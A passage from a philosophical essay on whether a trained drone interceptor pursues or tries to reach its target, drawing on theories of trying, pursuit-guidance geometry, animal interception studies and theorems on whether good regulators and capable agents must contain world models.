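Ward considers agency one of three necessary conditions for being a person, along with self-awareness and theory of mind, the capacity to attribute mental states to others. He counts a system as an agent to the extent that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and goals or, equivalently in his view, to the extent that it adapts robustly in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. This standard does not depend on how a system acquired its behavior. A controller that does one short task under familiar conditions would score low whether its weights came from a million rewarded flights or from a faulty chip.

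## Whether pursuit requires trying, and trying a concept of it

None of these views of pursuit mentions trying, although in ordinary speech the two go together. A detective who tails a suspect without wanting to catch him is still trying to keep him in sight. This suggests a quick argument that the interceptor isn't pursuing its target: anything that pursues a target is trying to reach it, anything that tries has a concept of trying, and the interceptor has no such concept.

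Whether the argument works depends on what trying is. Philosophers disagree about trying in the sense of "try to open the door". They set aside the sense in which people try figs or smoking to find out what they are like.

### Four accounts of trying

One account restricts trying to cases of doubt or difficulty. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm, he does not usually try to raise it. But someone whose hand has just come out of a cast may have to try to make a fist. Ludwig explains in *Let me go and try* that supporters of this account think we say people are trying when we want to indicate that they might fail or that the task takes effort.

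The account that trying requires doubt about success gives odd results for drones. The drone that Gavin and colleagues trained didn't always catch a fleeing target, so its success was in doubt. But a better drone that never missed would not be trying at all, and would start trying once worn motors made it miss sometimes. Doubt isn't sufficient for trying either, because a marble rolling down a bumpy slope may also miss the hole, and the marble isn't trying. At most, we can use the account to decide when to say that something is trying, if we already consider it capable of trying.

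Others hold that trying accompanies every intentional action, however easy. Brian O'Shaughnessy defended this by imagining an onlooker who wrongly believes that something may prevent a man from acting. She can say that he will at least try, even if she doesn't know whether he will succeed. If she is right, then he tried even though nothing stood in his way. We seldom say "he tried to raise his arm" about someone who raised it easily, because that would misleadingly suggest that something went wrong.

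Ludwig isn't fully convinced by O'Shaughnessy's claim. He imagines deciding to stay in bed for an extra half hour on a Saturday while an onlooker thinks he has a compulsion to get up and work. He finds it very strange to say that she knows he is trying to stay in bed. But even if O'Shaughnessy is right, his claim is about intentional actions, so it implies nothing about the interceptor until someone has shown that its turns are intentional.

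On Ludwig's own account, "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door", where the something might be turning the handle or pushing. Trying is not a separate event from these actions, so an engineer examining the network should look for an intention, not for a component that does the trying.

Ludwig also distinguishes trying to hit something from guiding a missile towards it. In a video game described by the philosopher Michael Bratman, a player steers one missile with each hand towards a separate target. The two games are linked so that she can't hit both targets, and she wants to hit either one. Bratman says that she is trying to hit each of them. Ludwig replies that she guides each missile towards its target but is only trying to hit one or the other. He then changes the rules so that she wins only by hitting both. She still guides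 each missile separately, but now she is trying to hit the pair, and hitting just one would not be a partial success. If Ludwig is right, what she is trying to do depends on what she intends and not only on where she steers the missiles, so the interceptor's accurate guidance doesn't show that it is trying to hit anything.

Ruben (2016), in *A conditional theory of trying*, proposed an account that seems more promising for the interceptor because it doesn't refer to any inner event. Ruben (2022), in *Reply to 'attempts'*, puts it roughly as follows:

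x tried to G if and only if, had x been in circumstances C, x would have G-ed intentionally.

Circumstances C include having enough skill and meeting no obstacles. Ruben points out that such conditionals can be false and that we could in principle test them. An engineer can test one for the interceptor by rerunning a missed flight in a simulator without the obstacle.

However, the test leaves out the word "intentionally", and the account would be far too broad without it. A marble held above a funnel would count as trying to reach the hole, because it would get there if released. The simulator can show that the interceptor would have hit the target, but not that it would have done so intentionally, and Ruben doesn't supply a test for that. In the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Action* (2018), he says that he has little to say about intentions and nothing about beliefs or desires.

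Ruben's account also faces an objection unrelated to machines. William James described a patient of Landry's who had no sensation in one arm. A doctor blindfolded him, asked him to raise the arm at a signal, and secretly held it down. When the blindfold came off, the patient was surprised that his arm had not gone up. Most philosophers agree that he tried to raise it. Ruben explains this by saying that he would have raised it if nobody had held it down. Helen Steward (2018), in a review of *The Metaphysics of Action*, worries that this gets the explanation backwards. She suggests that the patient would have raised his arm because he had already done his part, and that we might as well call that event a trying. Ruben replies that many truths have no particular thing that makes them true, and that conditionals may be among them.

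We can construct a similar case for the interceptor by disconnecting its motors from its network, so that the network still issues commands but the vehicle doesn't respond. The interceptor would have flown at the target if the motors had been connected, and someone who agreed with Steward could also point to an event, the issuing of a command. Even so, nobody who doubted that the interceptor tries when it flies would conclude that it tries when disconnected. The two philosophers disagree about what makes it true that an agent tried, but both start from a patient who is clearly an agent.

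Three of these accounts presuppose intention. O'Shaughnessy's claim applies to intentional actions, Ludwig's definition mentions an intention, and Ruben's conditional has an intentional action in its consequent. So it would be circular to argue that the interceptor must have an intention because it is obviously trying. The doubt-or-difficulty account doesn't mention intention, but it doesn't give a sufficient condition for trying.

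Holguín and Lederman (2024), in *Trying without fail*, deny that trying requires an intention, which might offer a way out of the circle. In one of their examples, you play chess against a much stronger friend who would be equally devastated to lose or to notice that you weren't doing your best. You try to win, but you don't want or intend to. The example is convincing, but it doesn't help the interceptor. You try to win because you have a reason to make the attempt apart from any reason to succeed, and Holguín and Lederman suspect that such trying is a mark of cognitive sophistication. They allow that trying may be a reliable sign of belief, desire and intention in much of the animal kingdom.

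### What Don tried to do

Jenkins (2019), in *Expected utility and intentional action*, uses an example to show how "try" differs from other descriptions of an action. Don walks into his bathroom and flips the light switch, which alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. Don was both lighting the bathroom and alerting the burglar, but he tried to do only the first. Unlike the woman in Davidson's example, Don has no thoughts about burglars. An observer who saw only the switch, the light and the fleeing burglar could not tell what he had tried to do.

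A successful interception can also be described in many ways. The vehicle hits the target, makes a loud noise, ends its own flight, and perhaps destroys the most expensive drone in the fleet. If it is trying to do anything, it presumably isn't trying to do all of these. Experiments that separate the outcomes can rule some of them out, for instance by giving the vehicle a target that makes no noise when hit. But what Don was trying to do depends on how he understood the situation, and it isn't clear that the interceptor understands its situation in any way.

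Jenkins makes this dependence on the agent's outlook precise. A person tries to bring about an outcome X if three conditions hold:

1. She performs some action D that is available to her.
2. By her own estimate, X is more likely if she does D than if she doesn't.
3. By her own values, she expects to be better off if X happens than if it doesn't.

The third condition is meant to separate aims from side effects. Sam can win a race only in her lucky shoes, which running will wear out. She tries to win but doesn't try to wear out her shoes. Suppose winning is worth 10 to her and losing the shoes is worth −3. The total value is then 7 if she wins, −3 if she wears out the shoes without winning, and 0 if she keeps them intact. If she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning when the shoes wear out, the expected value of wearing them out is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × (−3), or −1. This is worse than 0, so the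 definition correctly implies that she isn't trying to wear them out.

But if Sam thinks her chance of winning is 50%, the expected value rises to 2, and the definition implies that she is trying to wear out her shoes. This can't be right, since a better chance of winning doesn't make the damage something she is aiming at. The definition needs more than a comparison of average outcomes to distinguish what Sam wants from what merely comes with it.

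Still, Jenkins is right that the estimates and values have to be the agent's own. Nobody designed any component of the interceptor to store the probability of contact or how good contact would be. An observer could assign it such estimates and values from how it flies, but this is Dennett's intentional stance again, and by that standard a thermostat would also count as trying to warm the room.

To try to light the bathroom, Don needs some grasp of light and switches, but he doesn't need to think that he is making an attempt. He probably doesn't think so unless the bulb has blown. Jenkins's conditions likewise mention the agent's attitudes to the outcome but not to its own trying. So trying can depend on how an agent sees the situation without requiring a concept of trying.

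### Trying to try

Holguín and Lederman argue that anyone who tries to do something also tries to try to do it. This may seem to support the claim that trying requires a concept of trying. If trying to open a door requires some grasp of doors, then trying to try would seem to require some grasp of trying.

Holguín and Lederman call an action "agentially perfect" if nobody can try to do it without doing it, or do it without trying to. Few human actions qualify. People try to stay calm and fail, and they start wars without trying to. Holguín and Lederman claim that trying itself qualifies, because trying to do something and trying to try to do it are the same thing. They compare trying with beginning something or being in the middle of it. Asking when you began to begin to give up drinking would just be a bizarre way of asking when you began to give it up.

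They also appeal to what we would say in particular cases. If someone asks whether you tried to lift a rock with your mind, you can't sensibly answer, "No, but I tried to try." It is hard to imagine what would have gone wrong. Conversely, if someone advises you to try to try something impossible, you can follow the advice by pushing against a brick wall that you know won't move. Ludwig also thinks there is no gap between trying and trying to try. On his account, "trying to try" sounds odd because the first steps towards doing something with the intention of opening the door are just the first steps towards opening it.

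One objection uses the example of a yoga student who seems to try to do something without trying to try. His instructor tells the class to breathe from the diaphragm naturally, without trying to, and he ends up doing it deliberately. Holguín and Lederman reply that this is plausible only if "try" means "consciously try". Tennis players try to put spin on the ball, and writers try to spell words correctly, without thinking about it. In the sense that doesn't require conscious thought, they say, the student did try to try, because he was trying to follow advice about how to breathe.

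Another objection is that simple animals try to do things but lack the concepts needed to try to try. Holguín and Lederman give two replies. The first is that we can truly report what an animal is trying to do using concepts the animal lacks. If a bear has a girl's phone in its mouth, her uncle can truly say that the bear is trying to eat his niece's smartphone, even if the bear has no concept of smartphones or nieces.

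This is compatible with Don's case, in which Don can't be trying to alert a burglar he has no idea is there. Don doesn't represent the burglar at all, but the bear represents the phone in some way, perhaps as a thing to chew, and the uncle simply uses his own words to identify it. Trying requires the agent to have some grasp of what it is trying to do, but not of every term in a true report of it. So a bear might try to try to eat the phone without having any concept of trying.

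Their second reply is that animals may have the concept after all. People say that a spider knows the fly is trying to escape, and Holguín and Lederman argue that any reason to dismiss this remark would be an equally good reason to deny that flies try. This seems wrong. A fly's struggle against the web is some evidence that it is trying to escape, but to show that the spider knows this, we would need evidence about the spider, such as its responding differently to a struggling fly and to a dead one that the wind shakes in the same way. Even then, the spider might be responding to something else about the fly.

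The first reply is enough for their purposes. If trying to try just is trying, then whatever is sufficient for one is sufficient for the other. Anything that tries can then also be truly described as trying to try, but it doesn't have to meet any further requirement. The thesis doesn't show that the interceptor tries, but it also doesn't support the claim that the interceptor would need a concept of trying in order to try.

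### Whether trying requires a grasp of failure

An infant stretches for a toy just out of reach, shifts her weight and stretches again. We can say she is trying to get it without knowing whether she can think of herself as making an attempt. The same is true of a dog at a closed door. If infants and dogs lack the concept of trying, then trying doesn't require it. If they have the concept, they are not counterexamples to the claim that trying requires it, but we would still have been right to say they were trying before we knew.

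How children learn also suggests that trying comes before the concept of trying. A child presumably acquires the concept partly from her own efforts, such as reaching for things and sometimes failing to get them. If those efforts weren't attempts until she had the concept, it would be hard to explain what she learned it from.

Some actions may require the agent to have a concept of them. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that people can greet, marry or promise only intentionally, and it is hard to see how anyone could marry without some idea of marriage. But marrying, unlike reaching for a toy, depends on social rules that the participants have to know about, at least roughly.

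There is a better argument that the network isn't trying. At launch, the interceptor may be pointing 30 degrees away from its target. Its commands reduce that angle, but the angle doesn't count as a failure or its reduction as a success. For an attempt to fail, something has to determine what would have counted as success and that the attempt is over. In the trials where Gavin and colleagues' drone faced a hovering target, most failures ended at a ten-second limit set by the experiment, but nothing ended for the network at that point. If attempts are things that can fail, one might conclude that the network only corrects errors and that the attempts exist only in the engineers' records.

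Landry's patient didn't notice his failure when it happened, so trying can't require an agent to notice every failure. But he was surprised when the blindfold came off, which means he had expected his arm to be up and could recognize that it wasn't. If we disconnected the interceptor's motors and then gave it input showing that it hadn't moved, it would just issue the next command.

One reply uses Millikan's historical standard of failure, since a system can fail by it without grasping it. However, a broken can opener also fails by this standard, though it has never tried to open a can. A historical standard can explain why something has gone wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that anything was trying.

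Even if trying requires a sense of success, it is doubtful that it also requires any particular belief about the chances of success. McGinn, in *Trying*, holds that trying requires appropriate beliefs about what is possible, and that nobody can try to do something while believing it impossible. He considers a man who jumps for the moon with no view either way about whether he can reach it. But an infant who reaches for the moon may be in that position, and she seems to be trying. People who push on a wall to prove that it won't fall also seem to be trying, although they are certain that they will fail.

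The argument from failure suggests that an agent must be able to register, at least sometimes, whether it has got what it was after. This is a weaker requirement than the quick argument against the interceptor needs. The infant plausibly meets it, since she stops reaching and starts to play when someone hands her the toy, and cries when someone takes it away. She can register whether she has the toy without representing her reaching as an attempt. This ability is closer to the representation of a goal that the second view of pursuit requires. The interceptor may well not be trying, but the reason would be that it has no representation of success, not that it has no concept of trying.

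### What a concept of trying would add

Even if trying doesn't require the concept, a controller that could represent its own attempts might be able to do things the interceptor can't. It might notice that an attempt had failed, change its method or give up, and report what it had been doing. An engineer could test for each of these abilities, but simpler mechanisms could pass most of the obvious tests.

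To test whether a controller notices failure, the engineer could put it in the same position twice, with the same speed and view of the target, once just after takeoff and once just after a miss. If it registers the miss, something about it should differ between the two. The interceptor can't pass, because it has no memory. But a counter would pass if it went up by one each time the distance to the target stopped shrinking and began to grow. In a stricter test, another vehicle would destroy the target just before the controller arrives, so that the target is gone but the controller didn't hit it. A contact sensor on the nose would be enough to distinguish this from a hit.

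Changing methods is harder to imitate. Suppose a net surrounds the target on every side but the top. The engineer can see whether the controller keeps flying into the net or eventually comes in from above. But a controller that worked through a list of maneuvers, moving to the next after each miss, would also pass this test. To rule that out, the test must require a maneuver that was neither on a list nor in the training. A controller with a model of the world might find one, but it could do so by recalculating from its current position, as a chess program does after its opponent's move, without any record of having tried and failed. Even if the net were invisible, the controller would only need to mark that route as closed. Passing would be good evidence of a model of the world, but not of a concept of trying.

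To test for giving up, the engineer could release a target that flies faster than the interceptor can, then check whether the controller stops chasing it and starts again when the target slows down. A network without memory could learn to do both. The interceptor's inputs include the target's relative velocity, so a penalty for wasted effort in training might teach the network to idle whenever a target was pulling away too fast.

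Carrying on doesn't show that an agent lacks the concept of trying either. A wall-builder who wants to show customers that his wall is strong will push against it as hard as he can, knowing that he will fail. People can care about an attempt apart from its result, which seems to require a concept of an attempt. Ludwig discusses an offer of a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, whether or not the runner succeeds. To earn the money honestly, she has to know what would count as a real try.

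An engineer could similarly reward a controller for genuine attempts rather than for hits. The reward program would need some measure of a genuine attempt, such as how fast the vehicle closes on the target. The controller could then learn to close fast without any idea of what the measure stood for.

Reports of trying are the easiest evidence to fake. If a program printed "trying to intercept" at every launch, its message would be correct on every interception flight. A language model could write a convincing account from the flight record, but it would be describing the flight as an outside observer would.

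A better test would use a controller that intercepts some vehicles and escorts others. During the approach, when the flight path fits either task, the engineer could switch the internal state that encodes the current task, then end the flight before the path changes. If the report names the new task, it depends on that internal state and not just on the flight path. But a wire from the task state to a display would also pass this test, without representing the task as something the controller was attempting.

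Someone could build all of these devices into one vehicle, and it would pass every test so far without having a concept of trying. A concept would connect the abilities, because the same representation of a failed attempt would affect the choice of method, the decision to quit and the report. The engineer could look for such a state after a miss, alter it, and see whether all three changed in a sensible way. Since a concept of trying also applies to others, she could check whether the state appears when the controller watches another vehicle chase a target and miss. A counter that responds only to the controller's own distance from the target would not pass. An infant trying to reach a toy might not pass either, so failure would be evidence that a controller lacks the concept, but not that it isn't trying.

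## Following a moving target when conditions change

Where the interceptor flies depends on the rule that links its measurements to its commands, not on whether anyone calls its flight an attempt. Two rules can work equally well on ordinary flights and still behave very differently when something unexpected happens, as a numerical example of a single chase shows.

### Two rules for one chase

The interceptor starts at the origin and flies at a steady 10 metres per second. Its target starts 100 metres to the east and flies due north at 6 metres per second. For simplicity, this example ignores height and assumes that the interceptor can turn instantly.

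Under pure pursuit, the interceptor always points its nose at the target's present position. Its path curves, because the target keeps moving north, but there is a shortcut to the time of contact. Let r be the distance between the vehicles, θ the angle between north and the line to the target, and x = r cos θ the distance by which the target is further north. Then

dr/dt = 6 cos θ − 10

dx/dt = 6 − 10 cos θ

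Multiplying the first equation by 10 and the second by 6 and adding them makes the cosines cancel:

d(10r + 6x)/dt = 36 − 100 = −64

At the start, r is 100 and x is 0, so 10r + 6x is 1,000. This sum falls by 64 every second and reaches 0 at contact, so the chase takes 1,000/64, or about 15.6 seconds.

The other rule keeps the target's bearing, the compass direction from the interceptor to the target, constant. The bearing starts due east and stays there if the interceptor moves north as fast as the target does. With a total speed of 10 metres per second and a northward speed of 6, the interceptor flies east at √(10² − 6²) = 8 metres per second and covers the 100 metres in 12.5 seconds. Its heading is about 37 degrees north of east throughout.

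The interceptor doesn't need to predict the meeting point. Suppose it sets off due east. The target then drifts north in its view at 6/100 of a radian per second, or about 3.4 degrees per second. If the rule is to turn in the direction of the drift, and to turn faster when the drift is faster, the interceptor will swing north until its own northward speed reaches 6 and the drift stops. Missile engineers call this proportional navigation. The rate of turn is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, multiplied by a constant that is often between 3 and 5. The interceptor senses the target's relative position and velocity, which together give the drift at that instant, so even a network without memory can follow the rule.

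The rule also handles unexpected changes in the target's motion, provided the interceptor can detect them. If the target stops after 5 seconds, it is 60 metres due east of the interceptor, whose northward motion makes the target appear to drift south. The rule turns the interceptor's nose back to the east, and it reaches the target a little over 6 seconds later, although nothing in the vehicle predicted the stop.

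### When the target disappears

Suppose a cloud hides the target from three different controllers after 5 seconds. A reactive rule bases its commands only on the current measurements. A controller with memory also keeps track of where the target was and how it was moving. A model-based planner predicts where several possible courses would lead and chooses the best.

When the target disappears, the constant-bearing interceptor is 40 metres east and 30 metres north of where it started, and the target is 60 metres due east of it. If the interceptor keeps its heading and the target flies on, they meet at 12.5 seconds as before. If the target has stopped inside the cloud, the interceptor flies past it. Its course is 37 degrees off the line to the target, so it comes no closer than 60 × sin 37°, or 36 metres.

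Pure pursuit has the opposite result. After 5 seconds the nose points straight at the target, so a vehicle that keeps this heading will hit a target that has stopped and pass about 32 metres from one that has flown on. Neither vehicle contains a forecast. Each keeps the heading its rule had produced when the cloud hid the target, though an observer might say that the pure-pursuit vehicle expects the target to stop and the other expects it to keep moving.

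Keeping a heading doesn't require memory either, as long as the network learned in training to fly straight when the target reading is missing. The vehicle's heading still reflects the earlier measurements. So flying through the cloud and hitting the target doesn't prove that the interceptor has memory.

Engineers could test this by adding a gust that turns the vehicle due east while the target is out of sight. A reactive rule will continue due east and pass 31 metres from a target that is still moving north, whereas a controller that remembers its old course will return to that course. A gust that pushes the vehicle 20 metres south without turning it is a harder test. A controller that remembers only its heading will miss by 20 metres, but one that keeps updating an estimate of the target's position can work out a new course.

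Memory does not help if the target has actually stopped in the cloud. The controller acts as if the target were still moving and misses by the same 36 metres. A planner does too, unless its model includes a reason for targets to stop in clouds. This miss is therefore poor evidence that a controller has no model.

The engineers could tell the planner apart from the controller with memory by letting the target fly into a winding tunnel and giving each controller a map. A controller that only projects the target's last known velocity will aim at solid rock. The planner can work out where the tunnel ends and wait there. The tunnel has to be new to the controllers, because a reactive rule trained on many flights at one tunnel could have learned to head for its exit.

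### Reversed steering and a decoy

Crossing the left and right steering wires does more than stop the interceptor from reaching its target. *Gravity and active acceleration limit the ability of killer flies*, a study of a small predatory fly, gives a formula for pure pursuit: the rate of turn is k times the angle between the heading and the target. Its simulations use a k of 20 per second. At that value, the angle halves every 35 milliseconds if the target is far enough away that its direction barely changes.

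With the wires crossed, the same rule makes the angle double every 35 milliseconds. The angle stops growing when the vehicle points directly away from the target, because the rule now corrects any deviation from that heading. Someone who saw only these flights would conclude that the vehicle was built to avoid contact.

A planner may do no better. If its model still describes the old wiring, it will predict that banking left brings the nose left, choose to bank left, and make the same mistake again at the next moment. Remembering the target's path doesn't help either. A record of recent commands and the turns that followed does help if the controller can use the mismatch between them, for example by revising its model or by drawing on training with both kinds of wiring. Reversed steering therefore tests whether a controller can correct how it uses its own controls, regardless of whether it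 plans.

The interceptor doesn't sense color, so the decoy test requires adding a camera system that picks out the vehicle to chase. Suppose every target in training was orange, and the engineers then release a grey target and an orange decoy. If the camera system has learned to pick out orange things, all three controllers will go after the decoy, and the planner will probably get there first. Like the mouse's yellow wrapper, the decoy shows what a controller is directed at but doesn't show how it gets there.

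A decoy that appears mid-chase can also show whether a controller has memory. If the real target is orange and a second orange vehicle appears 40 metres from it, a reactive rule may switch to the decoy if it is closer. A controller with memory can reject the decoy because the target could not have moved 40 metres in a hundredth of a second.

### How people and animals intercept things

A fielder running to catch a high ball has much the same problem as the interceptor. One solution is the gaze heuristic, which applies the constant-bearing rule to a vertical angle. The fielder watches the ball, starts running, and adjusts speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This works once the ball is descending, because if the angle stays constant while the ball's height falls to zero, the fielder's distance from the ball must also fall to zero.

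While the ball is still rising, the angle of gaze has to increase, and the fielder can use a related rule, which is to run so that the tangent of the angle rises at a steady rate. Suppose that the ball travels at horizontal speed u and lands after T seconds. If we ignore air resistance, its height at time t is (g/2)t(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is u(T − t). For someone standing at the landing point, the tangent is the height divided by the distance, or gt/(2u), which rises at a steady rate. If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the observer, and if it rises more and more slowly, the ball will land in front. A fielder who keeps the rate steady by running will reach the ball without knowing where it will land.

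Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball or Only How to Get There?*, filmed skilled fielders running forwards or backwards to catch balls from a bowling machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the acceleration of the tangent of their gaze's angle of elevation to the ball at about zero. A fielder who follows this rule runs through the right place just as the ball arrives, even with air resistance, which would complicate calculating the landing point.

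Some insects also seem to manage with simple feedback. In *Interception by two predatory fly species*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the hunting flights of robber flies and killer flies in three dimensions and found that proportional navigation explained them. In *Avoiding obstacles while intercepting a moving target*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2022) put a large object in the robber fly's path. The fly swerved and in many cases still reached its target. Two feedback rules were enough to account for this behavior, even though it looks like planning. One was proportional navigation, and the other turned the fly away from the obstacle more sharply the faster the obstacle expanded in its view.

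A single animal can use different pursuit rules in different directions. In *Two pursuit strategies for a single sensorimotor control task in blowfly*, Varennes, Krapp and Viollet (2020) let male blowflies chase a moving dummy. The flies kept the dummy straight ahead in the horizontal plane, as in pure pursuit, but at an angle of 23 degrees in the vertical plane, which led to interception.

The best evidence against a purely reactive account comes from dragonflies. According to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*, species that hunt from a perch catch between 83% and 97% of the prey they pursue. Their flight paths resemble proportional navigation but fit several other guidance rules just as well, so the paths alone couldn't show how dragonflies steer.

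In *Internal Models Direct Dragonfly Interception Steering*, Mischiati, Lin and colleagues (2015) tracked the position and orientation of a dragonfly's head and body at the same time. In flight, the head keeps turning to follow the prey while the body rotates beneath it. If the head only reacted to movement in the image, it would always lag, because vision takes time. The head movements were predictive, and the angle between head and body appeared to guide the body into line with the prey's flight path. They concluded that the dragonfly steers mostly by using internal models of its body and the prey's motion, and reacts directly to what it sees when the prey moves unexpectedly.

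The dragonfly's model only predicts, over a short time, how its own turns will shift the image and how the prey will keep moving. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the dragonfly imagines several routes and compares them, as the planner does. Its apparent use of constant bearing may also be limited. Chance (2019), in *Strategies of dragonfly interception*, reports that dragonflies hold a constant bearing only briefly, just before capture, and that the strategy isn't always the best one against prey that can maneuver quickly.

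There is similar evidence from other species. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* found that separate forecasts of the prey's motion and the fish's own motion best explained how the fish hunted. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior* found that pursuers sometimes changed direction before they could have seen the target turn, and sometimes when the target didn't turn at all. These mistaken turns are especially strong evidence of prediction, because a rule that only reacts to the target would not be expected to produce them.

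### Finding out what a controller controls

William T. Powers, who developed a theory of behavior based on feedback, described a test for a controlled variable in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). The test is a way to find out what a system is keeping steady.

1. Guess which quantity the system is controlling.
2. Work out how much some disturbance would change that quantity if the system did nothing about it.
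3. Apply the disturbance and measure the change.
4. If the quantity changes about as much as predicted, discard the guess. If it changes much less, check that the system's own actions are cancelling the disturbance, and that control breaks down when the system can't sense the quantity.

Powers liked to demonstrate this with two rubber bands knotted together. One person holds an end and keeps the knot over a dot on the table while the experimenter pulls the other end around. She is controlling the position of the knot, so her hand moves a lot to keep the knot almost still. An onlooker may think she is copying the experimenter, because her hand mirrors his.

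The same test can distinguish the two rules for the interceptor. Suppose the target speeds up from 6 to 8 metres per second 5 seconds into the constant-bearing chase, when it is 60 metres away. If the interceptor did nothing, the bearing would drift by 2/60 of a radian, or nearly 2 degrees, per second. If the bearing hardly drifts and the heading swings from 37 to 53 degrees north of east, the interceptor is controlling the bearing. An interceptor using pure pursuit would let the bearing drift but keep the angle between its nose and the target constant.

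Neither rule controls the distance to the target, though contact normally follows from what each rule does control. If the target flies directly away at 12 metres per second, the gap grows by 2 metres every second. But the target stays dead ahead and its bearing doesn't change, so neither rule produces a correction. Even a vehicle with spare power wouldn't use it to catch up.

The tests may disagree about the interceptor's goal, which is awkward for the view that steering towards a target is enough for pursuit. Tests of persistence and plasticity suggest that the goal is contact, while Powers's test may identify it as the bearing. A supporter of the view could reply that people also reach their goals by controlling something else, as the fielder does. But the fielder would speed up or give up if the ball were getting away from her. It is unclear whether the trained interceptor would use extra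 thrust, though its training may have taught it to do so by penalizing distance.

### The good regulator theorem

The fielder and the robber fly suggest that a system can stay on target without a model, which seems to contradict a famous theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anyone who designs a regulator has to build a model, and that the brain must work by modelling its surroundings.

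Conant and Ashby give as one example a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The bird comes from different angles in different winds, and events in the hunter's brain have to combine with events outside it so that the shot hits. Conant and Ashby define successful regulation as making the entropy, or randomness, of the outcomes as low as possible. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system it regulates is in the same state.

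To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. Making the more likely outcome even more likely would lower the entropy, so the regulator isn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore have the same outcome. Choosing randomly between them achieves nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator always picks the same one.

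This result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. *General agents contain world models* points out that a regulator that does the same thing in every state also satisfies the theorem, and nobody would call that a model. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, so a regulator that merely copies its input would also count. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success, since an interceptor that passed exactly 36 metres from every target would have a constant outcome. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that an optimal regulator need not be a model if it is more complicated than necessary.

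Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, identifies two requirements that the definition leaves out. A model has to make predictions that represent variables in the system, and the agent has to be able to use those predictions to guide its actions. The dragonfly's anticipation of its prey seems to meet this standard, but a table that pairs target positions with turns doesn't.

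In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a revised version of the theorem. They count an agent as a good regulator if some set of combined agent and environment states contains only acceptable states, and the agent and environment never leave that set once inside it. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in the set. They prove that these beliefs change consistently as the agent acts and senses.

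Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the sense is broad enough to include a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" that things are as they should be never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this and call some models trivial. A detective who eliminates suspects one by one, keeping track of who has been ruled out, is at the other extreme. The interceptor is closer to the doorstop because, although the beliefs an observer attributes to it could change with each measurement, none would carry over to the next.

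Wentworth asks instead when a regulator has to build a model, and gives four conditions. The regulator must make optimal decisions. It must receive some information early and store it until it acts. It must store no more of that information than it needs. And its task must depend on information that arrives later, with enough possible tasks that any difference in what it knows about the system could matter. Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over the system's state, given the early information.

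In an ordinary chase, the interceptor meets almost none of these conditions, because everything it needs arrives at once and it has only one task. When the target is hidden, the interceptor has to keep information. It would also have to handle different tasks if it were told only afterwards whether to hit the target, escort it or stay out of its way.

### What robust agents must have learned

More recently, Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, considered an agent that does nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment. They proved that, in almost all such decision problems, someone could reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. If the choices are optimal, the reconstruction is exact.

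In a simplified case, an agent has to aim at the left or right side of a cloud before a target emerges. Left alone, the target comes out on the left with an unknown probability p. We tell the agent that we will force the target out on the right with probability q, and otherwise leave it alone. The target now emerges on the left with probability (1 − q)p, so the agent should aim left as long as this is more than a half. If we raise q gradually and the agent switches sides at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. We have learned p by watching the agent, so the agent's policy must already have contained that information. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to work out which variables affect which, and how strongly.

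The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with changes to every variable that matters to its success, and the proof assumes that it knows what has changed. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. Aiming at a cloud meets this condition, but steering doesn't, because each turn alters what the interceptor faces next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, but they haven't proved it.

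*General agents contain world models* does cover actions that change the environment, but it considers new goals and not new surroundings. Each goal is a sequence of up to n steps, and the agent's chance of achieving it must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment must have a finite number of states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its workings must not change over time. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to a certain next state, the estimate recovered from the agent is off by at most

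√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When P = 0.5 and an agent falls at most 10% short of the best possible success rate, the estimate could be off by as much as 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of 10 steps, but by at most 0.075 if it can handle goals of 100 steps.

The proof again relies on a choice the agent makes. Suppose a drone in gusty wind reaches a ledge on some fraction of its attempts. We give it a goal it can achieve in two ways: it can begin with one signal and then reach the ledge on at most k of its next n attempts, or begin with a second signal and reach it on more than k. A competent agent picks the signal whose outcome is more likely. If n is 100 and the drone switches from the second signal to the first when k rises to about 70, it reaches the ledge about 70% of the time.

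The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of their next action. The paper proves that nobody can extract even a partial model of the environment from such an agent's policy, however good the agent is. But the method can still work when agents don't fully satisfy the result's assumptions. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states, it recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, even though every trained agent failed completely at some goals.

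Two papers have since weakened the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and that act partly at random, though the model that can be recovered is less accurate when the agent acts randomly. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that agents do well on average, and shows that they need a form of memory when they can't see everything.

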